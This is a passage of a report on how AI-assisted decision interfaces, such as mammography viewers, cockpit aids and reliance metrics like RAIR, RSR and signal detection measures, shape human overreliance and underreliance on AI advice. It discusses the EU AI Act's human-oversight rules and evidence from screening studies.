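# Interface design and human decision quality in high-stakes AI-assisted decisions

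## Automation bias, usability and the role of the interface

In an AI-assisted decision, a computer system produces an assessment and a person makes the final decision. For example, a radiologist decides whether to recall a patient, or a caseworker decides whether to stop a benefit. The interface is the part of the system that presents the assessment to that person. It includes what appears on the screen, how it is worded, when it appears, and what the person has to do to accept or reject the assessment. These details affect how well people decide.

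In German breast screening, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently, and a consensus conference follows if either sees something suspicious. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists could choose, case by case, whether to use a viewer with AI built in. (Some of the study's authors work for the company that makes the viewer.) Before the radiologist opens a case, the worklist may show a "normal" tag, which the software gives to examinations it rates as highly unsuspicious. If the radiologist calls a case unsuspicious but the software rates it as highly suspicious, a second feature, the "safety net", displays an alert and marks the suspect region on the image. The radiologist must then accept or reject the suggestion.

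Radiologists see the tag before any images, so it can affect both what they expect to find and how fast they read. Median reading time was 16 seconds for tagged cases, 30 seconds for cases with neither tag nor alert, and 99 seconds for safety-net cases. Some of that gap is surely legitimate, since the cases a good model classifies as unsuspicious tend to be easy. Eisemann and colleagues could not time readings outside the AI viewer, so nobody can tell how much of the speed came from the tag. The alert appears after the radiologist has reached a verdict, and challenges it. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, and 204 of those cases turned out to be breast cancer. A radiologist who marks a case normal and sees no alert is presumably also slightly reassured, whether or not anyone designed the interface to have that effect.

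Another viewer might show the AI's suggested category beside the image. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents graded mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion in breast imaging, and then reassessed them with the AI output in view. Residents who changed the category said they did so sometimes because the AI had pointed to a finding they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than their first judgment. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. Feeling surer can be reasonable, since agreement from an accurate system is some evidence, but residents can become surer without looking at the image again.

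### The reliance terms

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. It can lead to commission errors, where people act on wrong advice from the system, and omission errors, where they miss something because the system did not flag it. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) gives a clear example of commission errors. When the AI marked harmless features of brain scans as aneurysms, inexperienced readers rated 7 of 30 readings as unremarkable, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers' ratings did not change.

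Overreliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Overreliance is the older concern. In a 1997 analysis that later writers treat as foundational, Parasuraman and Riley called it "misuse" of automation and linked it to monitoring failures and biased decisions.

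Automation bias is the habit of accepting a system's output without checking it, while overreliance is the outcome of following the system when it is wrong. Either can occur without the other. A radiologist who accepts a correct AI tag without looking at the image shows automation bias but makes no error. If the radiologist instead studies an ambiguous image for two minutes and then sides with a mistaken AI, they have overrelied on it even though they weighed the evidence. An evaluator who has only the final decisions can observe overreliance but has to infer automation bias.

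Whether an error counts as one of omission or commission also depends partly on the interface design. Suppose the software and the radiologist both miss a tumour. If the software marked nothing, the radiologist has made an omission error, but if it tagged the scan "normal" in the worklist, the radiologist has followed wrong advice, which is a commission error by the definition above.

### The cockpit experiments

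The idea of automation bias comes from aviation, where the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied the effects of computers taking over the monitoring of flight systems in the 1990s. They and their colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated scenarios in which they could make errors of omission and commission. They attributed such errors to a mental shortcut in which people rely on automated cues instead of staying alert and searching for information themselves. Aviation Today (2000) described one result from simulated flights between Los Angeles and San Francisco, in which pilots received a false message that an engine was on fire. Virtually all of them shut down an engine, even though the experimenters had reminded them that five other indicators of fire were available. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone would not be enough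 to diagnose a fire.

Results like this left open whether people would miss just as much without automation. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka described an experiment that tested this directly. Eighty undergraduates flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each on a desktop computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters told this group that the gauges and map were always accurate but the aid was not. Out of 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six that needed a response and a wrong instruction for six others.

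Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not flag (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions (about 65%), although instruments on the same screen contradicted those instructions. Nearly a quarter of aided students followed all six.

The aid improved performance overall, with the aided group averaging 88.67 correct responses over all 100 events and the unaided group 83.68. Skitka's averages imply that the aid raised the share of correct responses by about 13 percentage points on the 88 events where it was right and lowered it by about 52 points on the 12 where it failed. At those rates, an aid that failed on more than roughly a fifth of events would have made the students less accurate than having no aid, if they had kept trusting it as much, which they might not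 have.

These were students doing a simple task for course credit, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold in a hospital. But the pattern of a net gain accompanied by new errors seems to occur in medicine too. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that AI support in MASAI, a large randomized trial in Swedish breast screening, raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut reading workload by 44%. It also cites smaller studies in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI was wrong.

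### Why people follow the machine

Skitka and colleagues' first explanation was that "most people will take the road of least cognitive effort", and following a prompt on a screen takes very little. Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, extend the point to language models, arguing that a fluent, coherent recommendation removes some of the work of building an alternative and so makes uncritical acceptance more likely. The experiment gives this account only mixed support. Students with the aid found the task just as difficult as those without it, reported the same effort, and tracked the target no better. Either the aid saved too little effort for them to notice, or saving effort does not fully explain the bias.

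Anchoring depends on the order in which a radiologist sees information. *Why we still miss breast cancers* (2026) describes it as staying fixed on an initial diagnosis despite conflicting information, often after relying too heavily on an earlier report. An AI's category could plausibly have the same effect if it is the first answer the radiologist sees. Confirmation bias may then add to the effect, as the radiologist looks for signs that the suggestion is right. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) raises this possibility but acknowledges that direct evidence from breast imaging is limited. In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), wrong AI suggestions lowered radiologists' accuracy. This result is consistent with anchoring, but the other explanations fit it nearly as well.

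People also defer to authority, and they may treat a computer as one. The article in Aviation Today adds that a belief in the computer's superior intelligence makes it more intimidating still. Yet the students did not hold an inflated opinion of their aid. On average they guessed that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. They thought it worse than it was and still followed it over instruments they knew to be perfect, so whatever deference they showed was hardly a considered belief about accuracy. Shared responsibility may explain more. People slacken when others share a task, and the students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. (This is a correlation, so students who had made many errors may have described the aid that way afterwards.)

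After a long run of correct advice, people come to expect that checking will find nothing, so they check less. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, links this complacency to conditions in which manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. The students had a competing joystick task running the whole time. Screening radiologists face a more extreme situation, because cancers are so rare among examinations tagged "normal" that it is very hard to stay alert for them. In the German study, 154,891 examinations in the AI group carried that tag, and 20 of them, about one in 7,700, led to a cancer diagnosis.

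If people never look at the contrary evidence, moving it closer to the advice might help, but a better layout will do little if they look at the evidence and discount it. In the student experiment, the gauges and the aid's messages shared one 14-inch monitor, so distance was not the obstacle.

### Two meanings of "usable"

Designers usually judge an interface by its usability. The international standard ISO 9241-11, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), defines usability as how far particular users in a particular context can reach particular goals with "effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction". Effectiveness is the "accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals". Efficiency is the resources used, such as time and effort, relative to the results. Satisfaction is how well the user's physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet the user's needs and expectations.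 ISO confirmed the standard in 2023, and it remains current.

Accuracy is therefore part of usability by definition, and a note in the standard warns that the concept is broader than "ease-of-use". In everyday speech, though, a usable system is one that people find easy and pleasant, and common instruments such as the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire, measure perceived usability. So a supplier can report high usability based on such a questionnaire, and a hospital can take that to mean the system leads to correct decisions, with each using a recognized sense of the word.

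The ISO definition doesn't settle the matter, because effectiveness depends on the specified goal. If the goal is to clear the worklist, a viewer that lets a radiologist accept a wrong category in one click scores well on all three components. It fails only if the goal is a correct diagnosis. The standard lists avoidance of harm as an outcome of use separate from usability. To judge a usability claim for a high-stakes system, readers need to know what goal the testers set and whether the testers knew the right answers.

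### Why a person decides at all

People are usually kept in the decision to catch the machine's mistakes, even though they readily follow wrong advice. *Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) describes the common assumption that professionals will use their expertise to correct or override faulty outputs, and notes that research has found this safeguard "important yet unreliable". Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute, said in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as a panacea.

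The German data show how uncertain the value of a human check can be. Radiologists still sent 8,032 of the tagged examinations to a consensus conference, which led to 1,905 recalls and the detection of the 20 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues then modelled a scenario in which no human read the tagged examinations and all of them counted as normal. Cancer detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls were 15% lower. Whether finding 20 cancers justifies about 1,900 recalls is partly a question of values, but in this setting catching errors is not enough on its own to justify having a human read every image.

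The other reason is accountability. Vaishya and Vaish hold that a surgeon who acts on a bad AI recommendation remains responsible for the operation. The patient can therefore hold the surgeon to account, whereas Sánchez notes that responsibility for the algorithm's part is spread across developers, deployers and users. This works only if the surgeon had a real chance to decide differently, which depends largely on the interface.

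Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Its first paragraph, in the European Commission's *Article 14* text of July 2026, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". The stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly and to disregard or override it. Paragraph 4(b), which names automation bias, requires the system to be provided in a form that enables users to remain aware of the tendency to rely on it automatically or too much, especially when it supplies information or recommendations for human decisions.

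None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The law firm Paul Weiss counts medical devices among these products, so the later date applies to a mammography viewer. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

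Paragraph 4(b) asks for awareness, but a second experiment by Skitka, with 144 students, suggests that awareness is a fairly weak remedy. Students whose training covered omission and commission errors followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events as everyone else. Adding "Verify" to each on-screen instruction made no difference to either kind of error. Paragraph 1 sets a more demanding duty, to make oversight effective, but Article 14 doesn't specify how often an overseer must catch a wrong output.

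## Setting a standard for human and AI together, and measuring reliance

An evaluator needs a baseline to judge whether an interface is good enough. One standard requires the person and the AI together to decide more accurately than the AI would alone. A looser standard requires only that the person do no worse with the AI than without it.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, gave names to two very similar standards. "Synergy" means that the combination beats both the human alone and the AI alone, and "augmentation" means that it beats the human alone. (Augmentation requires an improvement, so "no worse" is slightly weaker still. A hospital might accept a tie if the AI saved time.)

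A meta-analysis covered 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that reported the performance of humans alone, AI alone and both together. It included 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. On average, the combinations beat humans alone by 0.64 but fell short of whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On decision tasks, where people choose among fixed options, the shortfall was 0.27.

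The combination's performance depended heavily on whether humans or the AI did better alone. When humans did better, the combination beat both, with a g of 0.46, but when the AI did better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One team ran several tasks with the same interface, the same participant pool and an AI that was 73% accurate each time. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every answer it gave. At classifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves, a hypothesis that fits both results.

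The average predicts little about any particular product because results varied greatly between experiments. Participants ranged from doctors to students and paid online workers, and most of the AI systems were older, non-generative kinds.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, screen them and extract the data. Their October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Combinations again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the human or AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is less certain because only 54 experiments had also tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. The first may be somewhat inflated, since smaller experiments reported larger gains over humans alone.

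If the AI could lawfully and practically decide alone, the stricter standard is hard to avoid. A human check that lowers accuracy needs some other justification, such as accountability or protection against unusual cases that the test didn't include. If the AI may not decide alone, the natural comparison is with the unaided human, but that is a low standard. With the AI's help, the people judging hotel reviews beat it by 14 percentage points but still scored 4 points below the AI alone. Under either standard, it makes sense for a buyer to ask the supplier how accurate the human alone, the AI alone and the two together were on the same cases.

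### When a reviewer helps

Suppose an AI answers yes or no and a reviewer accepts or rejects each answer. Rejecting a "yes" means deciding "no", and vice versa, so the final decision is always correct when the reviewer accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice, and always wrong otherwise. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) builds its analysis on this property of two-option tasks.

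Let *a* be the probability that the AI is right, *w* the share of right advice that the reviewer rejects, and *k* the share of wrong advice that the reviewer rejects. Then:

accuracy = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)k

The AI alone would score *a*. The reviewer gains (1 − a)k by correcting errors and loses aw by spoiling right answers, so the reviewer helps only if the gain is larger than the loss:

k/w > a/(1 − a)

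The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is right. An AI with 90% accuracy has odds of 9 to 1, so its reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one.

In 1,000 cases with a = 0.90, w = 0.05 and k = 0.40, the AI gets 900 right and 100 wrong. The reviewer rejects 45 of the right answers and 40 of the wrong ones, leaving 855 + 40 = 895 correct decisions, five fewer than the AI alone. The ratio k/w is 8, just under the 9 needed to break even. The review therefore lowers accuracy even though the reviewer is clearly paying attention and can tell good advice from bad fairly well.

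A *k* of 0.40 is realistic, at least for experiments. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time when it came without an explanation and 37.7% when it came with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students in Skitka's flight simulation rejected about 35% of the wrong instructions.

The bar rises steeply as the AI improves, reaching 99 at *a* = 0.99. The same reviewer would then reject about 50 of the 990 right answers and correct 4 of the 10 wrong ones, leaving about 945 correct decisions, compared with 990 for the AI alone. To break even while correcting 4 errors, the reviewer could reject only 4 right answers. With *w* fixed at 0.05, no reviewer can help once the AI's accuracy passes about 95%, because even catching every error would not make up for the right answers rejected.

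A better AI makes the looser standard, beating the unaided human, easier to meet, even though it makes the AI itself harder to beat. If this reviewer would score 80% without the AI, they pass easily with either system, scoring 89.5% with one and about 94.5% with the other. The 2024 meta-analysis shows the same pattern. Where the AI outperformed the human, combinations beat humans alone by a g of 0.74, more than the overall average.

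A reviewer who can't tell right advice from wrong rejects both at the same rate, so k/w is 1. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that such a reviewer can never improve on an AI that is better than chance. For example, overriding a 90% accurate AI in a random tenth of cases would lower accuracy to 82%.

Their analysis also gives auditors a check that requires only a log of overrides and the AI's accuracy on those cases, not the right answer to each case. Reviewers whose override rate is more than twice the AI's error rate must be lowering accuracy, because even if they corrected every error, they would have overridden an even larger number of right answers. The limit is 20% of cases for an AI with 90% accuracy and 2% for one with 99% accuracy. An auditor can't tell from an override rate below the limit whether reviewers are raising or lowering accuracy, since they might be overriding cases the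 AI got right.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are in medicine. If correcting a wrong answer does *v* times as much good as spoiling a right one does harm, the threshold becomes a/(1 − a) divided by *v*. Judged by accuracy alone, recalling women with "normal" tags in the German screening study was a clear loss, with 1,885 needless recalls and 20 corrected errors. It was a gain if finding a cancer is worth more than about 94 needless recalls. Measures of reliance can't determine how many needless recalls finding a cancer is worth, so whoever sets the standard has to state the ratio they are using.

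With more than two options the bar is higher still, because a reviewer can reject a wrong diagnosis and replace it with another wrong one. *k* should then count only the wrong answers that the reviewer replaced with the right one. Both *w* and *k* depend on the cases, the interface and probably how often the AI has been wrong lately, as well as on the person, so an evaluator should measure them again after a major change to the model.

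### Agreement, switching and two ratios

An evaluator must know the right answers to find *w* and *k*, but can calculate two other common measures without them. The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the AI's answer. The switch rate is the share of cases in which a person changes their first decision after seeing that answer. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found each measure in eight of them. They point out that neither measure shows whether people followed the AI in the right cases.

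The two rates can leave out a lot, as a made-up example shows. A reader judges 100 yes/no cases with each of two interfaces. In each case, the reader records a first judgment, sees the AI's answer, and then makes a final decision. The reader never changes a first judgment that matches the AI's answer.

| First judgment | AI's answer | Cases | Final decision matches the AI, interface A | Final decision matches the AI, interface B |
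|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The agreement rate is 85% and the switch rate is 15% with either interface. But the reader makes 79 correct decisions with interface A and 71 with interface B. Alone, the reader would have made 70 correct decisions and the AI would have made 80.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two ratios that distinguish the two interfaces. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures how often people switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) measures how often people kept their own answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Interface A has a RAIR of 12/20, or 60%, and an RSR of 7/10, or 70%. Interface B has a RAIR of 40% and an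 RSR of 30%. A perfect score would be 100% on both, but Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will reach it in practice, because people can't detect some AI errors.

Both ratios leave out the cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. With interface A, the reader accepted 13 of the AI's 20 wrong answers, but had already made the same mistake unaided in 10 of those 13 cases, so the total exaggerates overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues think there is a major ethical difference between an AI leading a person to abandon a correct answer and merely failing to correct a wrong one.

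The break-even test, however, includes the cases of shared error. With interface A the reader rejected 8 of 80 right answers and 7 of 20 wrong ones, so *w* is 10%, *k* is 35% and their ratio is 3.5. With an AI that is 80% accurate, the reader needs a ratio of 4 to break even, and so falls one case short. An evaluator who used the RSR of 70% instead of *k* would get a ratio of 7 and wrongly conclude that the reader was improving on the AI.

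Schemmer and colleagues tested their ratios on 200 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant classified 16 reviews and could revise each answer after seeing the AI's verdict. Half the participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI. Without highlights, the RAIR was 29.59% and the RSR was 71.87%. With highlights, they were 38.87% and 69.45%, and only the rise in RAIR approached statistical significance (p = 0.05). So these participants mostly relied too little on the AI, and the highlights made them somewhat more willing to accept its correct advice without clearly making them more likely to accept its wrong advice. However, the experimenters had chosen the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them, an error rate no hospital would knowingly accept. People who see mostly good advice may behave differently.

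A rise in one ratio can look like an improvement if a fall in the other goes unreported. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants whose explanations included examples had a higher RAIR than those who saw only which features had influenced the AI's output, but a lower RSR than those who saw no explanation. The examples seem to have made people more willing to switch to the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct.

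Combined scores can mislead in the same way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised a measure of appropriate reliance that combines cases of correct and incorrect advice. The gain was 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but participants did not override incorrect advice more often. The paper warns against reading the gain as a sign that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

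### The cost of recording a first judgment

RAIR and RSR require a record of what the person thought before seeing the AI's answer. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this two-step procedure. Many workplaces never record an unaided judgment, and requiring one changes the task. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor on their own first guess. Someone who has just typed "benign" may feel a need to defend that answer, which would push RSR up and RAIR down.

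Ratios from a two-step test therefore describe an AI-second interface, and they may make an AI-first one look better or worse than it is. A viewer that shows the AI's answer immediately is probably better evaluated by measuring *w* and *k* in normal use and giving the same cases to a comparable group of readers without the AI. The evaluator can then apply both standards, but can no longer tell which individual errors the AI caused.

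Some interfaces already record a first judgment. The "safety net" in the German study does, and radiologists switched their judgment in 48% of the cases with an alert. Calculating a RAIR from that rate would require knowing how many of the rejected alerts had also marked a cancer, which can take years of follow-up to establish.

People's own accounts of how far they rely on the system are a poor guide to their behaviour, though asking them is much easier than measuring it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance correlated only moderately with how often participants followed the AI's recommendation (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation between people. A questionnaire can help explain measured behaviour but can't replace the measurement.

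These behavioural measures assume advice that a person can accept or reject. When a language model drafts a referral letter or a case summary, there may be no single answer to agree with. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, gave 47 people writing tasks with and without AI suggestions, and measured how closely each text resembled the suggestion in wording and tone. They scored the unaided texts against the same suggestion, since texts on one subject will overlap somewhat by chance. People who had seen a complete AI answer wrote texts more like it. The researchers had checked every suggestion for accuracy, so the overlap shows influence, but the study did not test whether people would have copied mistakes. To measure overreliance in drafting, an evaluator would probably have to plant errors in the drafts and count how many people leave in.

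Very little of this research has involved experts. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used lay people or online workers. The definitions also apply to experts such as radiologists and benefits officers, but typical values of RAIR and RSR may differ for them.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

A person can accept an AI's error without relying on the AI too much. If an AI is right 99% of the time and nothing in a particular case suggests that it is wrong, a sensible person will follow it and occasionally be wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and knows how likely the AI and the human are to be right in each case.

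They define the reliance level as the probability that a person's final decision follows the AI, given that the AI and the person's own judgment differ. They then calculate four scores:

- The **baseline** is the score from always following the AI or always following the human, whichever is better.
- The **benchmark** is the score of the ideal decision-maker, who picks the better-supported answer in every disagreement.
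- The **constrained benchmark** is the best score the ideal decision-maker could get while following the AI exactly as often as the real people did.
- The **behavioural score** is what the real people achieved.

Reliance loss and discrimination loss are both expressed as fractions of the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, which is the most that combining human and AI could add. Reliance loss is the benchmark minus the constrained benchmark, divided by that gap. It measures the performance lost by following the AI too often or too seldom overall. Discrimination loss is the constrained benchmark minus the behavioural score, divided by the same gap. It measures the performance lost by following the AI in the wrong cases.

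The 100 cases in the table can illustrate these measures if we assume that an ideal reader could always tell who was right. The baseline, here the AI alone, is 80 and the benchmark is 90, a gap of 10. The AI and the reader disagreed in 30 cases, and the reader sided with the AI in 15 of them, a reliance level of 50%. The ideal level would be 20 out of 30, or 67%. An ideal reader limited to 15 acceptances would score 85, which is half the gap below the benchmark, so reliance loss is 0.5 with both interfaces. Discrimination loss is 0.6 with interface A and 1.4 with interface B. With either interface, the two losses add up to more than 1, which means that the pair did worse than the baseline.

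A benchmark that assumes a perfect reader will overstate what people could have achieved if it ignores that real cases often don't contain enough information to show whether the human or the AI is right. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate both an upper and a lower estimate. Their method also needs the human's own judgment, so it has the same problem of how to record it.

The method gave a different explanation for the results of an earlier experiment with questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The original researchers had made the AI about as accurate as the participants, and they suspected overreliance when explanations brought no improvement. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the AI somewhat more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. If that holds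 elsewhere, an interface that simply lowers people's trust in the AI will recover little of the loss, and designers should concentrate on helping users see which answers are doubtful.

In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the human judgments. Such an experiment can show whether the AI helps people, but it can hardly show people improving on the AI, whatever the interface looks like. Calculating the gap between baseline and benchmark before paying for a trial is worthwhile, because a gap close to zero means the trial will have this limitation.

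### Sensitivity and criterion

Accuracy can also hide a change in how readily people call a case positive. An interface that displays many warnings might lead radiologists to recall more women without making them better at recognizing cancer. Signal detection theory, which describes how people distinguish signal from noise, separates willingness to call a case positive from ability to recognize one.

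It starts from two rates. The hit rate *H* is the share of positive cases that a person calls positive, and the false alarm rate *F* is the share of negative cases that the person also calls positive. The theory assumes that each case produces some amount of evidence in the person's mind. The amounts follow one bell curve for negative cases and another, further along the scale, for positive ones. The person says "yes" when the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity (d') is the distance between the two curves, and the decision criterion (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

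d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84. A d' of zero means the person can't tell the two kinds of case apart. A negative *c* means the person is inclined to say "yes", and a positive *c* means they are reluctant to.

Suppose a clinician has 80% hits and 20% false alarms without the AI, and 90% hits and 34% false alarms with it. The first pair of rates gives d' = 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 and c = 0. The second gives d' = 1.28 + 0.41 = 1.69 and c = −0.43. Sensitivity (d') is almost unchanged, but the lower c means the clinician has become more willing to say "yes", which increases both hits and false alarms. When half the cases are positive, accuracy falls only slightly, from 80% to 78%.

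Reporting only the rise in hits would make this look like a success. When the condition is rare, each extra case found also brings far more false alarms. Among 1,000 people of whom 10 have the condition, the clinician would find 9 cases instead of 8 and raise about 337 false alarms instead of 198. Accuracy would drop from 80% to about 66%. A lower criterion may still be right for a dangerous and treatable disease, but a hospital can lower its criterion by changing its guidelines, without buying an AI.

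In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, certified airport screeners and novices searched X-ray images with or without a diagnostic aid. Across both groups, the aid raised the average detection score slightly, from 1.81 to 1.91, and had a larger effect on response bias, the general tendency to answer one way or the other. Novices detected more with the aid, while certified screeners showed no measurable gain. There was no sign that the shift in bias differed between the two groups, so an aid may change how trained professionals answer without improving their detection.

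### The cost of ignoring a good aid

Signal detection theory also says how far a person should lean on an aid. After a "yes" from the aid, an ideal user demands less evidence before agreeing, and after a "no" they demand more. Suppose that half the cases are positive, that the aid is equally accurate on both kinds, and that its errors are unrelated to the user's own. The criterion that maximizes accuracy after a "yes" is then:

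c = −ln[a/(1 − a)] / d'

An ideal user relies more on the AI when it is more accurate and when their own sensitivity, d', is lower. After the AI says "yes", the user's response criterion, *c*, should be minus the log odds that the AI is right, divided by d'. After a "no", it should be the same number with a plus sign. For a user with a d' of 1.68 and an AI with 90% accuracy, *c* after a "yes" should be about −1.3. If the AI's accuracy rises to 99%, *c* should fall to about −2.7. If the AI's accuracy stays at 90% but the task gets harder, so that d' falls to 1, *c* should be about −2.2.

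*Leaving money on the table* (2025) concludes that people fail to increase their reliance on a diagnostic aid when its quality or the demands of the task call for it. In the experiment, 127 people performed a signal detection task with and without an aid, and the researchers varied both the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty from person to person. Participants always fell short of an optimal strategy, and fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. Their underreliance substantially reduced their accuracy.

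This fits an older observation, reported by McCarley in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, that people tend to disregard an imperfect aid even when its advice might help. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports an experiment that seems to conflict with this, in which participants used automated cues more efficiently on difficult tasks. The advantage was less apparent in a second experiment that mixed different types of automation at random. The two lines of work also use different standards. One compares people with their own unaided performance, and the other compares them with the best possible use of the aid, so an aid can help more on hard tasks even while people waste more of its potential benefit.

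Under the same assumptions, an ideal user who scores 80% alone could reach about 92% with an aid that scores 90%. They would reject fewer than 2% of the aid's right answers and about a third of its wrong ones. The reviewer in the earlier example caught more of the AI's errors, rejecting 40% of its wrong answers, but also rejected 5% of its right ones and scored 89.5% overall. With an aid that scores 99%, the ideal user would accept almost all of its answers and gain roughly one extra correct decision in 8,000 cases.

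General warnings not to trust the AI can therefore make decisions worse. They may well raise *k*, but people who become more suspicious of every answer will also reject more of the right ones, which raises *w*. When an AI is right 99% of the time, a rise of one percentage point in *w* cancels the benefit of a 99-point rise in *k*.

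## Finding out how often experts follow wrong advice

To judge whether a reviewer improves on an AI, an evaluator needs to know *k*, the share of wrong advice that the reviewer rejects. Measuring *k* in ordinary use is slow, because an AI that is right 99% of the time makes only about ten errors in 1,000 cases, and in medicine it can take years to learn which cases those were. Researchers therefore take past cases with known answers, attach wrong advice to some of them, and compare people's decisions on those cases with decisions made with correct advice or no advice. Testing the existing interface this way before any redesign gives the evaluator a baseline for the new one.

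To measure the harm from wrong advice, a study needs to compare decisions made with wrong advice to decisions made with no advice. Suppose radiologists classify 60% of a set of cases correctly on their own, 80% with right advice and 30% with wrong advice. Wrong advice lowers their accuracy by 30 percentage points, and right advice raises it by 20. A study with no unaided condition can report only the 50-point gap between right and wrong advice, which combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit from right advice. If right advice became more helpful, the gap would widen even though wrong advice did no more harm.

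The cases also need to be equally hard in each condition, and the surest way to do that is to use the same cases in all of them and rotate the cases among readers. Leroy, Lee and colleagues did this in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026) with software that suggests whether a child's records point to autism. Some clinicians saw a case with the software's mistaken suggestion, and others saw the same case as plain text.

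Small tests give only rough estimates. If readers reject 40% of wrong advice, a test with 100 decisions made with wrong advice will estimate that rate to within about 10 percentage points either way, and a test with 30 will estimate it only to within about 18. The uncertainty is larger if a few readers make most of the decisions. Planting more errors makes the estimate more precise, but people who keep seeing errors may become warier than they would be at work.

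### Radiologists and physicians given wrong answers

Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a BI-RADS category attributed to a new AI product that did not exist. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, to establish trust, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. Sánchez reports that inexperienced readers classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

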